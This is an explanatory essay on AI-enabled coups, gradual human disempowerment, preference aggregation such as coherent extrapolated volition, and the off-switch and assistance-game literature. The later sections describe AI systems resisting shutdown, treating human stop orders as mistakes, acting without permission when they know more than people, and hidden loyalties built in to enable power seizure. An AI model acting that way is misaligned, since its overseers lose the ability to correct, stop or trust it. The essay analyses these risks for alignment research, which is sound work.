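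*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who sometimes refuse orders. With sufficiently capable AI, a leader could replace them with systems loyal to him alone. A developer could build a secret loyalty into software that an army or a ministry later buys. A small group could also have sole access to a system that plans and hacks better than anyone who might oppose the group. According to the report, heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try, and established democracies are not safe.

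More obedient AI makes this danger worse, because a system that obeys every order also obeys illegal ones. The report therefore recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable ones.

Duvenaud doubts that democracy would last long once states stopped needing people. According to a summary of the same interview, he thinks democracy spread through competition, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. If that is the main reason, competition will stop favouring democracy when machines do the fighting and producing. Historians give other reasons, such as popular revolt and changing ideas about rights, and automation might weaken these less.

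### What oil wealth does to democracy

The closest historical evidence comes from governments that depend on oil revenue. In many countries rich in oil or minerals, ordinary citizens do worse than in countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have a similar effect. Rulers who get their money from oil have little reason to invest in their people, and governments and companies that get theirs from AI would have even less, because AI can also do the people's jobs.

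*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after people. It wrongly describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Many Saudis and Omanis live comfortably, helped by public jobs and subsidies, but they cannot vote their rulers out. Their countries are better examples of people getting much of what they want from a government they have little influence over.

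Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes this lack of influence. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. Ross also found signs that governments with oil money spend more on internal security and tax their people less, so people demand less in return.

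Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country may have been a dictatorship long before it found oil, so comparing it with other countries can mislead. They followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They concluded that oil did begin to hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil profits that foreign companies had kept.

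If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm comes from money that a government can collect without its citizens' cooperation. Heavy taxes on a few AI companies would bring in this kind of money. If the companies keep the profits instead, their owners will have the money and won't need the public.

The comparison with oil states could mislead in either direction. Oil states still need human police and administrators, so an automated state might depend on its people even less. But transitions to democracy are weak evidence of whether an established democracy would collapse. Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

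### Culture

Culture consists of the beliefs, stories and habits that people pick up from one another. AI can replace people as writers, musicians, teachers and companions. It would also remove an unplanned limit on the spread of harmful ideas. Movements that persuaded their followers to stop farming or having children tended to die out, so the ideas that lasted were mostly compatible with keeping people alive and productive. If machines grow the food and run the factories, ideas that are bad for people can spread without making the economy fail.

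Davidson, one of the thesis's main critics and a co-author of the report on coups, accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He still expects people to keep control of culture if they keep most of the money, because they will choose what to watch and read. He thinks people harmed by bad content will visibly do worse, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

Kulveit replied that this takes consumers' preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate in America. The people who run them have almost no economic power, but he thinks they affect the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that the AIs producing culture will have human owners who can direct them. A colleague of Kulveit's objected that people already produce clickbait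 for money, and that companies would compete to make the most clickable content.

Another participant drew a more hopeful comparison with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to it because no writer on the aristocrats' side was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1 per cent of the AIs producing content, their material might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose the side they found more convincing. This depends on AI not changing what people find convincing, which is a separate problem.

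Some of the change could come before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are faster than people working alone, and the assistants lead them to produce work that expresses values the humans would not have chosen, that work will displace what people produce alone.

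Losses in one area would also weaken people in the others. People with little income can't fund parties, newspapers or lawsuits, so they have less influence over the state. A state that doesn't depend on them has less reason to protect their savings or to restrain the companies that replaced them. If most of what they read describes handing power to AI as progress, they may not ask for protection.

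Davidson asked why the three areas wouldn't support one another instead, since all three start in reasonable condition. One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that they are closely linked, but thought they could just as easily weaken one another. This feedback amplifies whichever change comes first, and the most predictable early change is a fall in labour's share of income. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people have some other claim to what the machines produce.

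### Shares and basic incomes

If human labour earns almost nothing, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. Davidson therefore expects the economy to concentrate power among some humans rather than take it from all humans. Obedient AIs would invest the owners' money for them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition between easily copied AIs might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50 per cent.

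Only a small fraction of people now own enough capital to live on, but governments could spread ownership more widely. Davidson suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI and legally requiring them to invest it and spend only the yearly return. Their income would then not depend on the government agreeing to redistribute money every year.

Kulveit doubts that this would be secure, because it is hard to choose a fund that captures the growth when technology is changing the whole economy, and because property and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson answered that people already depend on the state in this way, so a switch from wages to investments changes little. A colleague objected that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. The colleague also noted that most people in the United States and Canada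 had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant replied that such rules make ownership more unequal by favouring the humans who are allowed to invest, but don't transfer it to AIs.

People may also formally own something but lose control over it. Kulveit's example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings, who had a large say in the charges and could spend the money. The office still bears the king's title, but he now has little say over what it charges or how the money is spent.

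A reader objected that English kings lost power partly through force. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up their powers partly because they knew what had happened to those two. The reader thinks, probably rightly, that this resembles a violent AI takeover more than gradual disempowerment.

A basic income, meaning a regular government payment to everyone, would leave people more dependent than owning shares would. Duvenaud expects many citizens to become something like full-time activists, because the only way to get richer would be to persuade the government to pay them more. People could still influence what firms produce by spending their payments, but they wouldn't regain the leverage of being able to stop work.

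### Would loyal AI advisers help?

People could also ask their AI systems where this was leading. Davidson finds it hard to see why the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power if truthful, highly capable assistants warned them in advance. These leaders are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. Ordinary people could also have AI advisers to watch politics for them and represent their interests.

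Kulveit replied that the answer depends on whom the systems obey. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials will end up approving decisions they have no real part in making. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't notice the problem and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

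Competition might stop leaders from acting on a warning even if they believed it. One defender of the thesis imagines two rival teams of humans and AIs, where only the more powerful team will survive the week. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. He predicts that the first team will survive but its humans will no longer be in charge.

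How fast this would happen depends on how much human control slows a firm's growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one that leaves everything to AI grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 9. The second firm will take about 500 years to shrink to 1 per cent of their combined size. If the growth rates are 20 and 10 per cent, it will take about 53 years. A critic of the two-team story answered that owners can let an AI make every business decision and still keep the right to spend the profits, which might barely slow the firm's growth. The story also assumes that governments can't require every firm to keep humans in charge.

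Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if developers learn to make AI follow instructions. He guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That offers ordinary people little comfort, because they could also lose all their influence if power were concentrated in a few dozen executives and officials.

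### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the thesis treats people as onlookers. He says it includes feedback that worsens each loss but omits feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. People whose income depends on AI companies might form a rival bloc to defend those companies, so he expects serious conflict rather than a smooth decline.

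He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. That control may slow the spread of AI, but it doesn't give ordinary people more influence.

Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to suppress any revolt. The machine-breakers are not a very encouraging precedent either, because by his own account their direct effect was often short-lived. Resistance is most likely to work while employers still need the people who resist. When American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on the use of AI, studios still needed them to write scripts.

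*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving much of the work on this problem until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 (none that matters) to 1 (strong and effective), and treats disempowerment as permanent only if the score is low and people have lost every realistic means of raising it. People can depend heavily on AI and still keep the power to change its goals and the rules it works under. To wait safely, they would need to keep that power until they noticed the problem. In a gradual decline, they might not notice until the police, the courts and the election offices already ran on systems that obeyed somebody else.

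## Which of a person's preferences should an AI act on?

If people have no leverage over a superintelligence, their preferences will influence it only if somebody built it to act on them. Its builders then have to decide which of a person's preferences it should follow when they conflict.

Suppose Dana has an AI system that plans her evenings. She tells it that she wants to read serious news, so an AI that acts on her stated preference gives her the news. When offered a choice, she nearly always picks videos of strangers quarrelling and watches them until one in the morning. An AI that acts on the preference inferred from these choices, which economists call her revealed preference, gives her the videos. If she knew how she would feel the next day, and had thought about why she keeps reaching for her phone, she would want to see her friends. An AI that acts on her idealised preference, meaning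 what she would want if she were informed and had reflected, suggests dinner with them.

Stated preferences give Dana the most direct influence, since she can change the result by saying something else. But she may have no settled preference to state, because a superintelligence would probably put people in new situations all the time. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people in new situations usually form their preferences by reflecting, and they give more stable answers when someone prompts them to think about the trade-offs.

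Dana's choices show what she does when she has to give something up, but they reflect more than her values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lists impulse, addiction and social pressure as other influences. A woman who puts her career before her family may be ambitious or may be giving in to other people's expectations, and her choice alone doesn't show which.

A standard model of choice shows how deep this problem goes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give it as

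P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

where P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, U(c) is how much she values it, and β is how reliably she picks what she values. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she always picks the best option. Suppose Dana picks the videos on nine nights out of ten and her friends on the other. Then β multiplied by the difference in value must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If β is 1, she values the videos more by 2.2 units. If β is 0.1, she values them more by 22. If β is −1, she values her friends more and keeps choosing what she likes less. Watching her for more evenings won't show which is true. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake.

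Idealised preferences seem to avoid both problems, because they leave out Dana's ignorance and her bad habits. But nobody can observe them, so an AI has to predict them, and Dana may not agree with the prediction.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for acting on idealised preferences is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed choice Fred's volition, and thinks that a helper who hands over box A hasn't helped him.

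Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone. The AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together for longer. Knowing more would correct errors like Fred's, and thinking faster would let people reach conclusions that would otherwise take them another week of thought.

Becoming the people we wish we were is a bigger change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The AI would also have to predict how people would influence one another, since nobody's views develop in isolation.

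Some of these predictions would be uncertain. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's future wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other, such as someone who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's current self. Fred would accept box B immediately, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

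"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, unlike in a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose 60 people each want something with a strength of 1 and 10 people each oppose it with a strength of 8. If we simply add up the strengths, the opponents win by 80 to 60.

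He also wants it to be easier to block an action than to start one. His example is a prediction that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That is a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecake, but not to fill everyone's life with it now.

Yudkowsky expects some agreement because many disputes rest on factual errors. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Where people don't converge, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. If their wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent.

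Yudkowsky objects to programmers choosing the goals themselves, because they are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more of a vote than anyone else. He points out that segregated buses are within living memory. Some practice that seems normal now may look just as bad later, and a fixed list of moral principles would preserve it. He also imagines al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence. Neither he nor they would want the other side's morality written in. He thinks the only advice both sides could accept is to ask what they would want if they were wiser, and to include everyone else. Tarleton (2010), in a paper with the same main title as Yudkowsky's, calls this a meta-level approach, in which the system discovers what goals people would want on reflection instead of being programmed with a particular moral theory.

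Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is also only meant to be a starting procedure. It could be replaced by a constitution, a legislature, or no AI at all, depending on people's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky called his essay on CEV obsolete within days of writing it, because he had confused this starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in.

### How much influence would one person have?

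Under CEV the system is still a function of people, but its inputs are whole minds and not stated preferences:

Y = f(M₁, …, Mₙ)

Here Mᵢ is everything about person i's mind that affects what she would want on reflection. Dana's includes her deepest values, so different values could have led to a different result. Disliking the result might not change it, because the AI may already have predicted that she would accept it after learning more. Yudkowsky suggests that silence might be a suitable answer to someone who disagrees. He guesses that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would stop them from developing their own philosophies. He adds that CEV would have no moral authority, so Dana needn't change her mind.

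Dana's objections could still count, because the AI should change its plans now if people would go on objecting after reflection. Yudkowsky also expects CEV to turn gradually into direct voting as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, the AI would act on its model of Dana, and she would have no sure way to correct that model.

One person's preferences among those of more than eight billion people would have little effect, and might have none. Yudkowsky says the AI may not need much detail about individuals, and that it might be enough to know, with 99 per cent confidence, that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree with some proposal. By the usual sampling formula, about 2,650 people chosen at random would give that precision, if the AI could extrapolate each of them perfectly. Roughly three million people would be left out for each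 one sampled, and any one of those left out could have had completely different values without changing the answer. Large groups would still have influence, because the sample would reflect a widespread difference in values. Yudkowsky would like his own choices to play a part, but he doubts that CEV needs them.

A few people would have far more influence. The programmers write the starting procedure, and Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts if they found the predicted results unacceptable. He also considers a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. This judge could block what billions of people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky worries about this because even most opponents of slavery in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if shown America in 2000.

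Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that humanity's volition would itself decide what code the AI ran, and he rejected the idea that the AI would be an outsider trying to satisfy that volition. Even if this fairly describes humanity as a whole, Dana as she is now would take no part in the decision.

### Problems with extrapolating people

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the two main problems are that such a program would be extremely hard to write and that human values may not converge. Convergence could also be harmful. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20 per cent of people care about kindness. The other 80 per cent might agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or to deny the 20 per cent any say. He calls this "a real possibility".

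He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. If he wrote down ten rights, he says, at least three would be wrong, and imposing them would amount to taking over the world. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) instead proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override, because achieving almost any set of goals depends on them. For example, the minimum would prevent an AI following CEV from deceiving people out of kindness, which it would otherwise do if it concluded that wiser people would approve.

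The paper concedes that honesty and lawfulness don't follow from every goal, so including them is a moral choice by whoever writes the list. The choice still seems reasonable, because people can check whether a system lies to them but not whether it has correctly predicted what they would think after fifty more years of growing up. The case for lawfulness is weaker, since governments that no longer depend on their citizens could pass bad laws.

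A harder problem is that the result may depend on how the reflection goes. If Dana's model first learns about loneliness and spends its imagined years with friends, it comes to see politics as a distraction. If it first learns about a corrupt government, it becomes a campaigner and sees quiet evenings with friends as self-indulgent. Both versions know more than Dana does and approve of the path they took, so their greater knowledge doesn't show which of them is the real Dana.

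Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about every attempt to clean up preferences. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions distort a choice, and a ranking of preferences doesn't contain the answer. Yudkowsky replies that people's extrapolated wishes can revise the method itself. He admits that different starting methods might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard, and says he would accept that as long as people ended up somewhere good. But that condition requires a judgement about what is good, which he wanted to keep out of the programmers' hands.

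Someone must also choose whose minds to include. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive at the time and let them decide whether to add chimpanzees. Extrapolating only what a six-month-old wants might not produce an adult, because the parents, not the baby, expect the baby to grow up. He therefore rejects giving each individual a separate, protected volition at the start. He argues that a collective procedure could later grant people that independence, but that independent individuals could never vote to return to a collective procedure.

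These objections don't make CEV worse than letting programmers write their own morality into a superintelligence, because programmers have less control when they choose how people reflect rather than the result itself. But they do show that CEV can't remove the programmers' influence, which Yudkowsky acknowledges when he writes that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision."

### If ants could give people instructions

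Extrapolation also assumes that a person would have preferences about matters she can't currently understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tests this by imagining that ants had made humans serve them. He sets aside whether the humans would obey and asks what the ants could have told them to do. He answers with seven short memoirs by these humans, each living under different instructions.

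| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Nobody studies disease, and an epidemic destroys the colonies |
| Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them |
| Study freely, but perform only the usual tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
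| Tell the ants things, but never act | They can report where food is but can't explain infection |
| Take only actions that ants would recognise | They steer infected ants away but may not use a fungicide |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They colonise other planets to protect ants that can never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council guesses, and engineers send ants off at nearly the speed of light |

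Some members of the council think ants might enjoy travelling so fast, because time would slow down for them and they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Others disagree, and the council gave up asking the ants long ago. An AI carrying out CEV would be in a similar position. An ant that understood relativity would be so unlike other ants that the council might learn nothing about them from its wishes. If the council simply maximises the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it will be acting mostly on human ideas about what is good for ants.

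Unlike ants, people have language, know there are things they don't understand, and can ask someone to act on what they would want if they understood more. Conitzer sees no reason to be confident that people could, even with help, learn to understand everything important that a superintelligence understands. Physicists have had quantum mechanics for a century, he notes, and still lack a good intuitive grasp of it.

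People can also rule things out without understanding the alternatives. Yudkowsky's Fred comes from a remote island and has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but he still wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. A system that gave extra weight to objections could use preferences like this, but they offer limited protection. The ants would certainly have objected to anteater farms, but they couldn't have imagined one in time to forbid it.

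Conitzer suggests that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence might discover them, and people might feel safer leaving decisions to it. Those decisions would then not depend on people's preferences at all. He asks whether we would accept the verdict if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

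Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should not aim to satisfy preferences, even idealised ones. People build their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. Better information helps Dana if she is wrong about the facts, but not if she takes up the cello and comes to love it, or learns to expect no company after years alone. In those cases her later self isn't simply better informed than her earlier one, so an AI needs some other reason to serve one over the other.

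They also argue that developers misdescribe their own methods. The raters in RLHF mostly judge whether a response meets a standard, such as being helpful or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that training uses a snapshot of these judgements, which doesn't update as people and the world change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give each AI system standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant ideally would, which means not pretending to know what a person wants, helping her decide without deciding for her, and refusing to harm others on her behalf. Such an assistant might tell Dana that she asks for news, watches videos and hasn't seen her friends for a month, and then let her decide how to spend the evening. This gives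 her more influence than CEV would, because she makes the decision herself.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how it connects with their other values. A ranking of preferences can show that a society accepted slavery and later rejected it, but not why this was progress. Written principles aren't enough either, because a short instruction can be read in several ways. An AI told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

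One method asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice. In one trial, the question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People would disagree if asked which advice they prefer, and they might offer slogans if asked for principles. When asked what to pay attention to, they give answers such as kindness and support, which they can agree on more easily. Some of that agreement may come from changing the question, since two people who both value compassion can still want her to get opposite advice. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical".

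Under all these proposals, someone must decide which norms or values count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate them, separately for each kind of system. Suppose most users say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would allow it, while a negotiated norm might give copyright holders a veto.

If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms those people would agree on in a hypothetical negotiation. This has much the same problem as CEV, because somebody has to model the negotiators and decide what a fair negotiation is. Their better argument is that people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. For example, drivers of every religion and party already keep to the same side of the road. Dana can also read a rule and campaign against it, which she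 can't do with a prediction about her future mind.

She gets that chance only if powerful parties have a reason to negotiate with people like her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume a world of many AI systems with rival owners, in which breaking an agreement harms whoever breaks it. They reject the idea of one system that optimises everybody's preferences, partly because they expect such a system to favour its creators' values. But if a superintelligence needed nobody's cooperation, its developer would have no reason to negotiate, so people would have to settle the norms before anyone built it.

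## Would an AI that is unsure what people want keep deferring to them?

Developers might not need to settle what people want before they build a superintelligence. They could build one that starts out unsure, treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they want, and lets them stop it when it gets something wrong. An AI defers to people if it lets them stop or correct it even when its own estimate favours continuing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the right kind of uncertainty would give an AI its own reason to defer.

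### Assistance games

Russell's proposal uses a model that researchers now call an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with probabilities for the things she might want and updates them as it watches her. If she makes coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, without wanting any coffee itself.

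The shared reward also gives her a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that she only wants paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but the robot can infer that she wants a mixture and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are worth 0.04 less to her this way, and the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

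### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a robot that is unsure what a person wants would let her switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, but it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

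Suppose she always judges correctly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0. The same must then be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

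For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 8, because she blocks the action when it is bad. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one, so waiting is worth 8 − 12e. Waiting is then better than acting at once only if e is below one third.

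Suppose the AI learns more about her and becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting is then worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the AI defers only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time.

| Chance that the action is good, according to the AI | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | The AI waits only if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
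| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Her judgement is equally good in every row, but it matters less as the AI's knowledge grows. She may still influence the AI through what it has learned about her, since different preferences would have led it to different conclusions. But she loses the ability to overrule its conclusions when they are wrong.

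The AI keeps deferring for longer when the stakes are high. If its plan has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 instead of 20, acting has a slightly negative expected value, so the AI should wait for the person's decision even if she errs almost half the time. This helps only if the AI recognises that its plan might be disastrous.

Real people don't err at a constant rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

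σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the AI's beliefs about U, s is how quickly her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and c is the chance that she overrides the AI's best guess. As the AI learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, leaving only the loss from her mistakes. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the AI's choice always depends on only five quantities.

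People would sometimes want an AI to defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a superintelligence might regard all adults much as we regard that toddler.

Designers could try to keep the AI less certain than its evidence justifies, but the paper finds that this makes the AI less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Waiting for an answer may also reduce what the AI achieves. At 99 per cent confidence, asking even a perfect judge gains only 0.2, so the AI would stop asking if the delay lost more than that. A system that works much faster than people would lose a lot from most delays.

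### When the AI knows things that people don't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that an AI may then stop deferring even to a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the deletion code is the legacy or the modern kind, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

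| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. She gets more of what she wants, but she has no say over legacy code, which is half the cases, and in one of those cases she would have been right to refuse because running the code is worth −1.

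Garber and colleagues prove that if a person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer to her without making the result worse. They also prove that if the AI knows everything she knows, there is a best plan in which it never defers. A superintelligence that understood people well enough would be close to the second case.

If the AI explained itself fully, the case for deferring would be restored, because the person could then decide with all the AI's information. But people might be unable to follow a superintelligence's explanation, just as Conitzer's ants could not understand infection. Telling the person more, but not everything, can also make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, the best plan has the AI ask less often,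 because she can judge one kind of code better, and that makes it worthwhile for the AI to run the other kind without asking.

### When the AI is wrong about what people might want

So far, the AI has started with a sound model of the person and lacked only the details. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the AI's programmers made a mistake in that model. In its example, the AI can take a safe action, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

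When the person tells the faulty AI to stop, it learns nothing about which of the two cases it is in. The risky action looks best to it in both, so it treats her order as a random mistake and carries on. This happens 5 per cent of the time and loses 50 points, which lowers the average score by 2.5. Even if every other case scores the maximum of 2, the average is below zero, and nothing the person says can change that. If the AI has a fixed rule to shut down on command, she can get an average of 0.9.

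Carey therefore wants a small, separate shutdown mechanism that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. He warns that a fixed rule isn't enough if the AI still has a reason to avoid situations where the rule applies. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt prove that an assistance-game AI will shut down when it should under certain conditions. These include that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows everything she has observed, and few real operators could guarantee either.

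Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if the AI is programmed correctly. An AI that is unsure of its goal can learn the goal by watching people, and once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown from the start.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that thinks people want the universe filled with either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. If it guesses, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. If people would achieve 60 per cent after switching it off (an illustrative figure), shutdown is better than guessing. But the AI can achieve nearly 100 per cent if it keeps running until it learns which one they want, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. People actually want neither, but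 the AI can't learn this by watching them because it never considered that possibility.

Russell replied that an AI would be certain of something so bad only if its designers had ruled out everything else beforehand. If the AI starts with a broad range of possibilities and expects to learn more, it will be cautious and ask permission. Continuing to observe people is also an action, so the AI should ask about that too unless it is certain to be harmless. He added that if the range the designers choose leaves out the true goal but includes one that gives people 99.9 per cent of the value, the result would probably be far better than anything people could achieve alone.

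He also rejected the complaint that his approach merely replaces the problem of writing down human values with that of writing down how to learn them. Someone who can't calculate a huge square root in her head still makes progress by writing down a method that works.

Yudkowsky agrees that a method for learning values would be simpler than a full list of them, but he expects that any method people can currently write down would lead an AI to settle on values far from what they want. The AI would stop learning once more evidence was no longer worth gathering, even if it was still unsure what people want. Nobody would need to stop the AI if the method were perfect, but the AI wouldn't let anyone correct a flawed one.

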